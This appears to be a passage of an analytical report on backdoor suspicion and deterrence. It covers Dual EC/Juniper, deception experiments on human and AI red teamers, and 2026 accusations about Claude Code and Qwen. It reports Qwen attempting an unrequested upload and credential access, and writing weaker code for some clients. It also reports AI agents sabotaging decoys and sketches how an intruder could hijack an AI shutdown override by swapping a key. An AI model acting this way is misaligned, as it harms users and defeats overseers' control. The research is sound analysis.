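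The intruders may not have needed the public explanation either. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history of the generator, notes that the cryptography company Certicom knew of the backdoor by 2005. Certicom's patent application, which included examples of how to exploit the backdoor, became public in July 2006. A capable team reading Juniper's code could have worked out the attack itself or found it in the patent application.

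The rival explanation seems to better explain why the intruders broke in. The published warning could still have helped them once they were inside, because they could have learned from it which constant to change. The warning probably did more to make searching easier than to make it look worthwhile.

The intruders only had to know that whoever chooses Q can hold the key, so the explanation of the mechanism was much more useful to them than the accusation against the NSA. They did not steal a key from the NSA or Juniper, and nobody outside knows whether a key to Juniper's original Q ever existed.

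NIST told its advisers that more than 50 approved cryptographic modules included Dual EC. If suspicion strongly attracted intruders, they might have tried the same swap in other products, but neither Bloomberg nor Checkoway and colleagues report another one. This is weak evidence, though, because such a swap is very hard to detect and many of these products used a different generator by default.

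### A suspicion that gave intruders nothing to use

The NSA also generated the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, using unexplained starting numbers called seeds. Felten pointed out that the NSA could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. The curves became very widely used, but nobody outside the agency knew of such a weakness, so the suspicion gave intruders nothing to look for in a product.

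In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained that the seeds came from a standard random number routine that somebody had started with the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate version of the program. The method produces about twice as many usable seeds as NIST published. Valsorda could not explain how the NSA chose among them, but saw the discovery as a reason to trust the curves more.

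Both sets of unexplained constants came from the same agency, but intruders are known to have exploited the design of only one. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Dual EC is famous partly because it ended badly. But the two cases fit the idea that suspicion of a backdoor is most dangerous when it comes with instructions for using the backdoor.

### Why Dual EC survived the suspicion

The reasoning behind B's reliance threshold implies that NIST should have dropped Dual EC as soon as anyone suggested that it might have a backdoor, because it was slow and the standard included three other generators.

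NIST asked whether a backdoor was likely and decided it was not. A NIST employee later told the advisers that the agency should have asked whether to include any algorithm that could have one. NIST had no elliptic curve experts on staff, so it deferred to the NSA, the agency with the most to gain from a backdoor. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) adds that the drafters ignored or played down outside criticism and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm.

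Juniper had a commercial reason to include Dual EC. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. But the Pentagon tied some future contracts to Dual EC, and NIST had approved it. Leaving it out meant losing business, while Juniper's customers would suffer most of the harm if somebody exploited it. A supplier in that position can rationally keep a feature that its customers would reject.

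The suspicion deterred some of the people who understood it. Felten reports that many cryptographers concluded from public information that nobody should use Dual EC. Microsoft and Cisco included it in products but made other generators the default. A project manager for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, wrote that he hadn't thought "anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it". Such expectations may have weakened the pressure to remove Dual EC from the standard, since leaving in a bad option seems harmless if everyone expects others to avoid it.

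The leaked documents had a much faster effect than six years of technical warnings. Kelsey reported that by December 2013 many vendors had scrambled to remove or disable Dual EC. NIST considered making new constants, which might have fixed the problem, but removed the generator instead, partly because the public no longer trusted it. This is fairly direct evidence that well-supported suspicion makes people stop relying on a system.

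Juniper kept Dual EC even then, because it believed its safeguards worked. Its engineers would have discovered the intrusion in 2013 if they had compared the Q in their current software with the one they had chosen in 2008. The laboratory that tested the firewalls for federal use had also missed that the second generator never ran. B could make the same mistake if its engineers answered the minister's accusation by checking the design documents instead of the software in the drones.

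### When an AI override changes hands

In the NSA's jargon, a backdoor that only the agency can use is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Somebody could steal the key to such a backdoor, but the Juniper case showed that an intruder can also alter the backdoor to work with a different key. The intruders gained the ability to read the traffic, and anyone who might have had it before 2012 lost it. They could potentially read the traffic of US military agencies, among other customers, and the Pentagon had itself pressed Juniper to adopt the algorithm.

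Felten had warned in June 2014 that a vendor or a malicious insider could gain a backdoor by substituting their own constants. By then the intruders had already done so, though nobody outside knew it.

The same could happen to an AI system with a remote shutdown command. Suppose B's drones check the command's digital signature against a number stored in their software, and shut down only if the signature is A's. An intruder who got into B's update server could replace that number. The drones would fly normally and pass their tests, but they would accept the shutdown command only from the intruder. A might still believe it could ground the fleet.

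An override that B's own leader installed for emergencies would also carry this risk. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that an intruder can take over an existing access mechanism with very small changes, whereas adding a new one to a program usually requires invasive changes that are easier to notice.

A backdoor that a model learned in training may be harder to take over. If a drone malfunctions when it sees a certain marker, that behaviour is spread through the model's weights, and there may be no single number to replace as there was in Dual EC. An intruder who discovered the marker could use it, but so could the state that planted it. To take sole control, the intruder would probably have to retrain the model. Anyone able to do that could plant a new backdoor, so the old one would save an intruder less work than Dual EC did.

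Using a learned trigger is also more likely to reveal it than using d is. Someone who knows d can decrypt recorded traffic without sending the firewall anything, but a soldier has to show the marker to the drone, whose cameras may record it.

Researchers easily found the intruders' swap once they compared one version of Juniper's software with the next, because so little had changed. Retraining can alter a large share of a model's weights, so B's engineers might learn from the same comparison only that somebody had updated the model.

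## An experiment in warning attackers that a network may be deceptive

Dual EC had a real flaw, so its history cannot show the effect of suspicion alone. Researchers can isolate that effect by warning people about a deception that does not exist. US government researchers and Sandia National Laboratories did this in the Tularosa study. The participants were more than 130 professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Some of the simulated networks contained decoys, fake computers that waste intruders' time and reveal their presence.

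The red teamers in this experiment were attacking a network, but their position was closer to B's than to an intruder's because they had to decide how far to rely on machines that an opponent might have rigged. They gained nothing by finding a decoy, whereas an intruder who finds an override could gain control of a fleet. The study therefore provides evidence on whether suspicion makes people rely on a system less and search it more, but very little on whether anyone would try to seize an override they found.

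### The four groups

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe the design in *The Tularosa Study* (2019). Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a company network with 50 real computers. For about half the participants, the network also held 50 decoys. A decoy answered a scan almost exactly as a real computer would, but every attack on it failed. Some participants read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network."

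Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 participants. One passage of their paper says that everyone who faced decoys got the warning, but their table of conditions shows that the researchers varied the warning and the decoys separately. This produced four groups:

| Group | Participants | Mean successful attacks reported | EternalBlue success messages | People with such messages | Mean EternalBlue alerts on real computers | People who stole valuable files |
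|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 235 | 14 of 34 | 3.87 | 9 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 95 | 7 of 28 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 93 | 10 of 29 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 107 | 7 of 29 | 0.87 | 2 |

EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows computers. The researchers had deliberately left several machines open to it, so it can be used to compare people who otherwise used very different methods.

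The warning-only group matters most here because its members suspected a deception that did not exist, as B would if the minister were bluffing. Only the warning could have made them behave differently from the first group. In the group with both the warning and decoys, the decoys also gave people real evidence that something was wrong.

### Did a false warning slow anyone down?

People who got only the warning reported 43% fewer successful attacks than people who got neither the warning nor decoys, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between networks with decoys and networks without them was significant (p = 0.011, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 90 experiments if decoys made no difference). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning alone on any measure they tried.

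The difference in EternalBlue messages looks even larger, at 235 against 95, but a few persistent people can produce most of such a total. At least one success was recorded for 41% of people in the first group and 25% in the warning-only group. With groups this small, that gap of 16 percentage points is compatible with anything from the warning slightly raising the success rate to cutting it by almost 40 points. The counts of reported attacks are noisy too, since some participants sent no messages all day and one sent 304.

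The warned people do not seem to have tried any less. The researchers later ran security software on the recorded traffic, and it flagged almost the same number of EternalBlue attempts per person on real computers in the first two groups (3.87 and 3.82). If the warning had any effect, it made people less successful.

The result was weak partly because many participants seem not to have believed the warning. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues scored each participant's belief in deception at the end of the day, from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). Warned participants averaged 3.21 and unwarned ones 2.58, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125). Real decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60, a highly significant difference. All participants had also learned beforehand that the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked, so even the unwarned had some reason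 to be suspicious.

This is roughly what one would expect of cheap talk. The single sentence affected people a little, but much less than a day with machines that misbehaved. B's engineers might likewise dismiss the minister's broadcast until a drone behaved oddly.

The researchers blame the tidiness of their simulated network. Real networks are full of mistakes and forgotten settings, which a suspicious person can take for traps. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. B's drones would also have plenty of ordinary faults to misread. Some participants misread even the tidy network. One who had faced no decoys complained that deception had made them spend "the majority of the day going down rabbit holes."

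### Searching sooner and committing less

Among participants who faced decoys, warned participants first touched one after 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for those who weren't warned (p = 0.035). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues considered whether the warning made decoys worse at delaying people or whether warned participants eagerly looked for the deception. They preferred the second explanation, and one warned participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". That explanation fits the earlier model's prediction that suspicion makes searching more worthwhile.

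The nine-minute gap is weaker evidence of hunting than it appears. Half the machines on these networks were decoys, and sending a single packet to one counted as contact, so the measure largely reflects how soon someone began scanning widely. The researchers also ran people in sessions of up to ten and tried to keep conditions similar within each session, so a few slow starts could have affected a whole group's average. The experiment also can't show whether a false warning has the same effect, because the warning-only group had no decoys to contact.

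After the first contact, warned participants looked at more machines than unwarned participants did but pursued fewer. They aimed attacks at twice as many decoys, 3.4 on average against 1.7, but only 11 of them tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the unwarned. They also triggered more of the alerts set off by a light scan and fewer of those set off by sustained probing. The unwarned group got about three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, apparently because its members kept retrying attacks that could not work and blamed themselves or their tools.

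The warning may have spared participants some wasted effort on decoys, but it didn't help them against the real computers. Warned participants who faced decoys made the fewest EternalBlue attempts on real machines, 0.87 per person. According to the paper's text, warned participants took longer to target their first real computer, 175 minutes versus 129, but its summary table shows the opposite order, and the difference was not significant either way.

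Only one expert in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy), the participant wrote. If B's engineers searched with the same suspicion, they might well reject sound drones along with compromised ones.

The warning may also have given people an excuse. The group with both decoys and a warning made the least progress, yet only 24% of its members wrote end-of-day reports that were mainly about failure, a slightly smaller share than in the group that faced neither. The researchers suggest that people felt less responsible when they could blame deception. A general whose drones performed badly after the minister's broadcast would have the same excuse.

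### Why red teamers may be bolder than commanders

The researchers had hired the participants to attack, so none of them could decline. The experiment therefore could not test the decision that matters most for deterrence, which is whether to use a suspect system at all.

The attackers also had little to lose. No defenders were watching the network, and attacking a decoy wasted only a few minutes. In B's reliance threshold, V/(V + L), that corresponds to a loss L close to zero and a threshold close to 1, so it made sense to carry on even if deception was almost certain. It is therefore unsurprising that the warning-only group attacked as often as the group without a warning. B has far more to lose, possibly a war, so the same suspicion might lead it to ground its fleet.

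Working alone for one day was also unusual for the participants. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), by the study's lead author, reports that more than 70% of them normally worked in teams and more than half normally spent a week or longer on a job. A team with more time might have found the decoys, or its members might have made one another more suspicious. All the participants came from the United States, and little is known about how American red teamers differ from criminal hackers, let alone from a foreign general staff.

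### A specific warning and a manual

Ferguson-Walter describes an earlier case study that was closer to real conditions but involved only three people. An established red team attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart.

On its first visit, the team knew nothing about decoys and launched 83% of its exploits at them, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines. The researchers then told the team that it had fallen for decoys. On its second visit, the team was more cautious and switched from Windows XP computers to Windows 7 ones, but this did not help because both kinds included decoys.

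On the third visit, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, was very confident that certain real machines were fake, and never worked out that the warning was false. On the fourth visit, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide. The team still found decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it now knew what set off an alert and avoided detection by using slower, older methods.

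The third visit is more worrying for B. The team had good reason to believe the false warning because the earlier one had been true. This gives some support to Mahnken's idea that a state that has revealed one hidden capability can make rivals suspect others. If A had once proved that it had an override in B's drones, a later bluff could keep B's engineers searching indefinitely, since a search that finds nothing can't rule an override out. But there was no comparison group, and the same three people learned something on each visit, so the case shows only that such a bluff can work.

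The user guide had a different effect, because it told the team how to behave, where the warnings had only told it to worry.

Ferguson-Walter later concluded that the Tularosa warning was too vague, because people could interpret "deception" in many ways. The specific warning in the case study slowed the team's first moves, while the vague one in Tularosa seems to have hurried people into scanning. The two studies differed in so many other ways that the wording may not explain the difference in behavior.

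### Looking for a softer target

In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'* (January 2025), Reeves and Ashenden studied how attackers plan. They gave ten professionals with offensive hacking experience a map of a simulated network and asked each to choose a route to the most powerful group of accounts. They then told the participants, falsely, that some points on the map were decoys, and asked them to choose a route again.

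Four of the ten could not give a specific route after the announcement. For the other six, the average route grew from 6.7 to 7.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Everyone planned first without the warning and then with it, so some of the increase could come from being asked a second time.

The participants' comments are more informative than the numbers. One participant was excited to spot an account with "default admin" in its name, but after the announcement thought it looked like bait and was inclined to avoid it. Another said, "I might give up and find a softer target". Reeves and Ashenden suggest that 40% of their participants were ready to look for softer targets. That seems too strong, because participants who failed to name a new route during an interview wouldn't necessarily have abandoned an attack.

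Even if the figure is right, it would apply mainly to attackers who don't care whom they attack. A thief can rob a different company, but an intelligence service that wants control of B's drones can't switch to an easier target. One participant thought that an attacker determined to get into a particular organisation would become slower and more methodical. Another said that a sophisticated attacker might buy the same decoy product to see what its traps looked like. An intruder could similarly obtain a copy of B's AI and study it at leisure.

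More recent work has mostly tested particular errors of judgement, not warnings. A January 2026 conference paper in ScholarSpace's *Cyber Deception and Cyberpsychology for Defense* concerns base rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how rare something is. The researchers gave a server features that suggested a weakness but made little sense in context. The features deceived expert red teamers, who performed worse as a result. If B's engineers reason the same way, one odd log entry after the broadcast could alarm them far more than Bayes' rule would justify.

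### AI agents that expect a trap

The intruder who responds to the minister's broadcast may send an AI agent to do the searching. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested what such agents do when they know about deception. The researchers had three open models attack networks with different mixtures of real services and decoys. The agents saw only the raw results of their probes in one condition, and also got an explanation of the known signs of a decoy in the other.

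The explanation raised the share of decoys that the agents correctly identified from 19% to 97%. The signs had appeared about equally often with and without the explanation, but without it the agents usually failed to see what the signs meant. On the one type of real service tested, false alarms fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142, so the explanation did not make the agents suspicious of everything.

A warning without an explanation had much less effect. Cordeiro and colleagues asked each agent for its next step twice, the second time after saying that decoys were present. Agents without the explanation switched to avoidance for 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 40% for agents with it. The agents were answering a questionnaire and did not have to act on their answers. Still, the result resembles the Dual EC case, where knowing the mechanism was more useful to an intruder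 than hearing the accusation.

This is also the only one of these experiments in which attackers could turn a concealed feature against its owner. The researchers supplied ways to sabotage some decoys and let the agents decide whether to use them. Agents given the explanation chose sabotage in 99% of these decisions, compared with 72% for agents without it. The agents had little reason to refuse, since the task described the exercise as an authorised test. A real intruder would first have to find a way to sabotage the decoys and would risk punishment for using it.

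Cordeiro and colleagues cite Tularosa as showing that a warning alone slowed attackers, but the results for the warning-only group don't support a claim that strong.

Other tests of AI attackers have used decoys without warnings. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of thirty with them. About 90% of its commands went to the decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions AgentSnare, a system that drew agents into an imitation computer and prevented any real break-in on 15 test tasks.

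The security company Horizon3 reports in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) that 21 AI models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red teamers. When models explicitly recognised a trap, they still attacked it about 73% of the time. The figures come from a vendor of automated security testing. The models also spotted more of the real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%), so they may have taken the bait more often partly because they flag more of everything. But if AI intruders do attack traps they recognise, suspicion alone would not keep them away from an override.

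For B, repairing the flaw probably matters more than what intruders suspect. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let a small AI model attack a mock database that leaked a working access key. The model stole the records in all 20 trials, but in none of 20 after Ghifiardi closed the leak. Leaving a fake key in place of the real one prevented no further thefts, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 trials. B could similarly close the maintenance channel and leave a harmless imitation to detect anyone who tried to use it. B would have to be careful about whom it blamed, because in another of Ghifiardi's tests a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one and used it instead.

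## The accusations against Claude Code and Qwen in 2026

The attackers in those experiments targeted imitation networks and test servers. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Chinese and Western organisations made accusations about hidden functions in each other's AI products. China's industry ministry warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the Canadian company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send a file to Beijing. These accusations resemble the minister's broadcast more closely than the earlier cases do, because rivals made them publicly about AI systems already in use. But the users were mostly companies writing software, which had less to lose than B's generals.

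### The quarrel over copying

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic told US senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had been copying Claude's abilities by distillation. The company counted nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Techzine's *A world turned upside down*. Anthropic called this the "largest known distillation attack" on its models and urged Congress to punish such copying, according to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Alibaba did not comment.

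Such copying is hard to catch, apparently because each account can look ordinary. The 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days averaged about 26 a day per account, which would be normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic had to work out that thousands of these accounts belonged together, so any hint about where a user really worked was useful to it.

The letter is also a reason for caution about what both companies said afterwards, because Anthropic wanted Congress to act against a competitor and Alibaba had good reason to change the subject.

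### What Claude Code did in secret

On 30 June a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported taking Claude Code apart. According to the post, every version since 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April, secretly compared a user's time zone and proxy settings with two hidden lists (a proxy is a computer that relays someone's internet traffic). One list reportedly included the networks of Chinese companies and AI laboratories, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. When Claude Code found a match, it changed the date format and one punctuation mark in its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's requests to the model.

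The user would not notice the change, but Anthropic's servers could recognise the altered prompt when they received it. If the date and the punctuation mark each had two versions, together they could sort users into four groups. That is enough information to flag a likely Alibaba employee but far too little to secretly send a file or a password.

Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed on social media that the mechanism existed. He described it as a test to counter distillation and account resale, and said the next release would remove it. So the accusation of secrecy was true. The technical details are less certain because they come from the Reddit user's analysis, and Techzine noted that no independent security firm had published a full audit.

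The mechanism was a backdoor only in the loose sense that it was a concealed behaviour triggered by a match with one of the lists. Nobody has reported that it let Anthropic control a user's computer or change what Claude did there, so it was not a hidden override. Anthropic could have closed the flagged accounts, but it had always been able to do that openly.

### Alibaba's ban and the official warning

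Alibaba reacted at the start of July by putting Claude Code on its internal list of high-risk software and barring employees from using any Anthropic products as of 10 July, Bork writes, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Employees had to uninstall the tools and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own programming assistant. Alibaba did not publicly confirm the ban, and Reuters based its report on a single source.

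On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry runs, warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code contained a built-in "backdoor" that could send information about a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. A time zone reveals a rough location and a company proxy can reveal an employer, so the warning described the risk fairly, even if "backdoor" suggested something worse. The database told companies to uninstall the affected versions or move to a newer, clean one, and to tighten control over which outside servers their programming tools could reach.

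Alibaba's reported ban went much further than the official advice. A company worried only about the hidden check could have updated its software, but Alibaba banned every Anthropic product and steered its staff to its own competing one. That looks like commercial policy, or retaliation for the letter to the senators. Security is also a reasonable explanation. Anthropic had hidden one feature for about three months, so Alibaba had grounds to wonder whether there were others. Mahnken similarly expects that when a state reveals one secret weapon, its rivals will suspect it has more. Alibaba needed only a modest suspicion to justify switching because it had its own substitute ready.

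Anthropic replied that it had never permitted the use of Claude Code in China. It had officially blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024, and majority Chinese-controlled companies anywhere since September 2025, but many Chinese programmers kept using the tool. The accusation therefore moved Alibaba's employees away from Claude Code, as Anthropic already wanted. Cai Peng, a partner at a Beijing law firm, called the location check a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company and expected others to follow Alibaba.

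The hidden check probably does not explain all of this distrust, because the US government had just shown that it could openly cut off foreigners' access. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline worldwide, even for its own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, the day of the Reddit post. A Chinese company deciding that week whether to depend on Claude would have been sensible to worry more about the next export rule than about the hidden check.

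### What publicity did to the hidden check

Anthropic responded quickly to the publicity and was already preparing the fix on 1 July. The hidden check was a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense, because anyone who knew about it could defeat it by changing a time zone or a proxy. By their criteria, Anthropic lost little by giving up the check, because exposure had already made it nearly useless against a careful copier.

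The check could not deter anybody while it was secret. The alleged copying campaign began about three weeks after version 2.1.91 came out, so the people behind it either did not know about the check or did not use Claude Code. The check may have helped Anthropic find the accounts, but neither Techzine nor Bork reports that it did.

An intruder gained almost nothing from the disclosure. The marks went to Anthropic with the rest of the prompt, so an outsider would have had to intercept that traffic to read them, and would then have had the user's requests too. The disclosure could help copiers, who learned which details to disguise. In this case, publicity may have made theft slightly easier without giving anyone control of a system.

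### A failed upload to Beijing

The suspicion in the other direction concerned a model that users can download. Many companies assume their data is safe if they run such a model on their own servers, because its maker then has no connection to it. Cohere challenged this assumption on 26 October in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*.

Cohere gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads a malicious file with curl, a common transfer tool, and then runs it. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket, or online folder, on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. Just beforehand, the model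 had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so the upload failed. The string also contained none of the information the model had gathered about the machine, as Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere repeated the prompt. A service handling ten million agent actions a week could still see as many as 100 attempts, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training.

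Such a rare behaviour is hard to study directly. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cohere instead used a shortcut called prefilling, in which it gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it write the rest, hundreds of times. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that 23% to 36% of these completions included the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials.

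Prefilling can also produce the behaviour it is meant to explain. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk to the prefill, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. A model that has just started writing a download command will naturally write an address next, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often Qwen would contact anyone unprompted.

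### What outside researchers made of it

Most of the outside researchers quoted in the press doubted that Alibaba had planted anything. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called the report "overblown" and guessed that the behaviour was an accident of training. A security researcher who goes by Kostas suggested that the model might have imitated an attack to look at the resulting logs, as a person writing a detection rule might. Franzen casts doubt on this explanation by noting that the rule concerned downloading and running a file, while the model tried to upload one.

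Training offers a more convincing explanation. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that AI companies train agents in practice environments, and that if Alibaba's environments stored files on Alibaba's cloud, a model could have learned to put files there and occasionally do so outside training. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model that pointed back to Cohere's training systems would deserve the same suspicion. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang accepted part of this argument, saying that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training and that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation."

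Cornelißen lists several gaps in Cohere's evidence. Cohere published the record of only one incident, and that record ends before the result of the upload command. Nobody had run other companies' models under the same conditions, so Qwen might not be unusual. The bucket did not exist when VentureBeat looked for it, although it might have existed during Cohere's test.

Cohere ran the prompt again and the model did the task correctly, which is also evidence against a simple backdoor, because a trigger in the prompt's wording should normally have worked again. One repetition cannot rule out a trigger that works only occasionally, but an override that fires once in 100,000 calls, at a moment nobody chooses, would be of little use to a key holder.

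Cohere released its traces after developers asked for more evidence. One initial sceptic who read them found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports this judgement, citing TechCrunch.

### Check Point's 64 replays

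On 29 October the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), a test of where the model was trying to send its files. Check Point cut off Cohere's recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

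There were 52 different destinations in 64 attempts, so no single one can have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the time. A spy who planted this behaviour would want the files to reach an address they controlled. An attacker might rotate through many addresses to avoid detection, but would gain nothing from invalid ones. The result fits much better with a model making up plausible addresses than with one that had memorised a destination.

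In another test, starting from an earlier point in the record, Check Point swapped the order of two transfer tools in a command that checked which ones the machine had. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command. Because such a trivial change had an effect, the behavior again looks more like a habit than a plan.

Both tests began after the model had already started to use a tool, so they cannot show how often it would do so when asked only for a detection rule, as Wes stresses and Check Point acknowledged. The model could also have a backdoor with a trigger that neither company tried. In more systematic tests, researchers have planted loyalties themselves and checked whether auditors could find them, but in this case nobody knew whether there was anything to find.

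Wes concludes that users should withhold broad autonomous authority from the model until somebody has investigated further, because the attempted upload was unsafe whatever caused it. Cornelißen advises blocking all outgoing connections except those a task needs. With such limits, a company can keep using a suspect AI and greatly reduce what it stands to lose. B did not have this option in the earlier model, where it either flew its drones or grounded them. B might do something similar by limiting its AI to logistics, though a drone that needs outside communications would be harder to isolate.

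### Could somebody have claimed the bucket?

Cohere's report may have created a small opening for an intruder. The bucket's name was public but the bucket did not exist, so somebody could in principle have created one with that name and waited for files to arrive. This would have resembled the takeover of Dual EC, except that the intruder would not have needed to break in.

An intelligence agency would have gained too little from that bucket to justify the effort. If a service with ten million actions a week produced 100 upload attempts, and at most a fifth went to that bucket, the bucket would receive no more than about 20 files. The only known upload was a worthless test string.

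None of the published accounts mentions anybody trying this. They describe probing by a journalist who checked the bucket, developers who read the traces and a security company that replayed the command. Suspicion had brought Qwen a good deal of free scrutiny within three days. The lack of reported attempts is not strong evidence that suspicion attracted no intruders, because an intruder would have kept quiet.

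### Weaker code for American clients

Blocking a model's network access does not help if the danger is in the code it writes. On 21 October, five days before Cohere's announcement, the company Hirundo published a study of Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba programming model. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that the model wrote less secure software when told that the client was an American defence contractor.

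Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to build the same small web service, where users could register, log in and store private text. Only the phrase naming the client changed. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also built 190 for each of two neutral prompts, one naming a local football fan club and the other naming no client. In a further test, Hirundo added a security instruction to the US contractor prompt and the two neutral prompts, and the model built 70 apps for each.

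Hirundo then attacked the apps with exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. Hirundo counted an app as exploitable if it ran and let users register and log in, and at least one attack succeeded. It separately checked whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's private text.

| Comparison | Measure | Named client | Comparison client |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor against Chinese contractor | Exploitable apps | 70% | 59% |
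| Hong Kong democracy group against neutral clients | Apps that leaked all users' private text | Nearly half | About a third |
| US contractor against neutral clients, with a security instruction | Exploitable apps | 74% | 59% |

Hirundo calls the first gap a 19% increase, but the rise from 59% to 70% is 11 percentage points. If all 190 apps in each group ran, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points, given random variation. So the effect is probably real on this task, but its size is quite uncertain.

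The task was not typical. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo tested only one model in this way, chose the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11, and deliberately picked extreme cases for the American and Hong Kong clients. A task chosen for its large gap is a poor guide to how much weaker the model's code is in general. As of 1 November, no outsider had repeated the study and the Qwen team had not responded.

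Two earlier tests found effects in the same direction. The security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models did worse when told that the client was the US government, and that vulnerabilities in Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. Hirundo found a much smaller effect. It counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, but differences in the tasks may also explain part of the gap.

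### Is the coding gap an override?

The behaviour has the form of a backdoor, with the client's name as the trigger and weaker code as the result, but Hirundo acknowledged that its study could not show whether the gap was deliberate. Language models learn many associations from their training data, and one of them could make code for an American contractor worse without anyone at Alibaba intending it.

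Hirundo thinks the cause is the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It retrained the model to remove this alignment, and the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. But in another comparison, the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interpreted this as the effect shifting from the client's country to its type of organisation. This weakens the political explanation, because politics should matter less for a model that has supposedly lost its political alignment.

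A user who knows the trigger can try to avoid it. A defence contractor, for example, could leave its name out of the prompt, although the surrounding code might still reveal it. Testing the finished software would be safer because it would also catch the many flaws unrelated to the client. Even the Chinese contractor's apps were exploitable 59% of the time.

An intruder learns little of use from the study. For someone who wants to break into an app that Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American contractor, it raises the estimated chance of success from 59% to 70%, which makes the attack worth about a fifth more. Anyone with a 59% chance would probably have tried already. The attacks are available off the shelf, so nobody needs a key held by Alibaba or Beijing. A government that wanted this weakness in American software would have to share it with every other hacker.

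### Users stayed while officials grew warier

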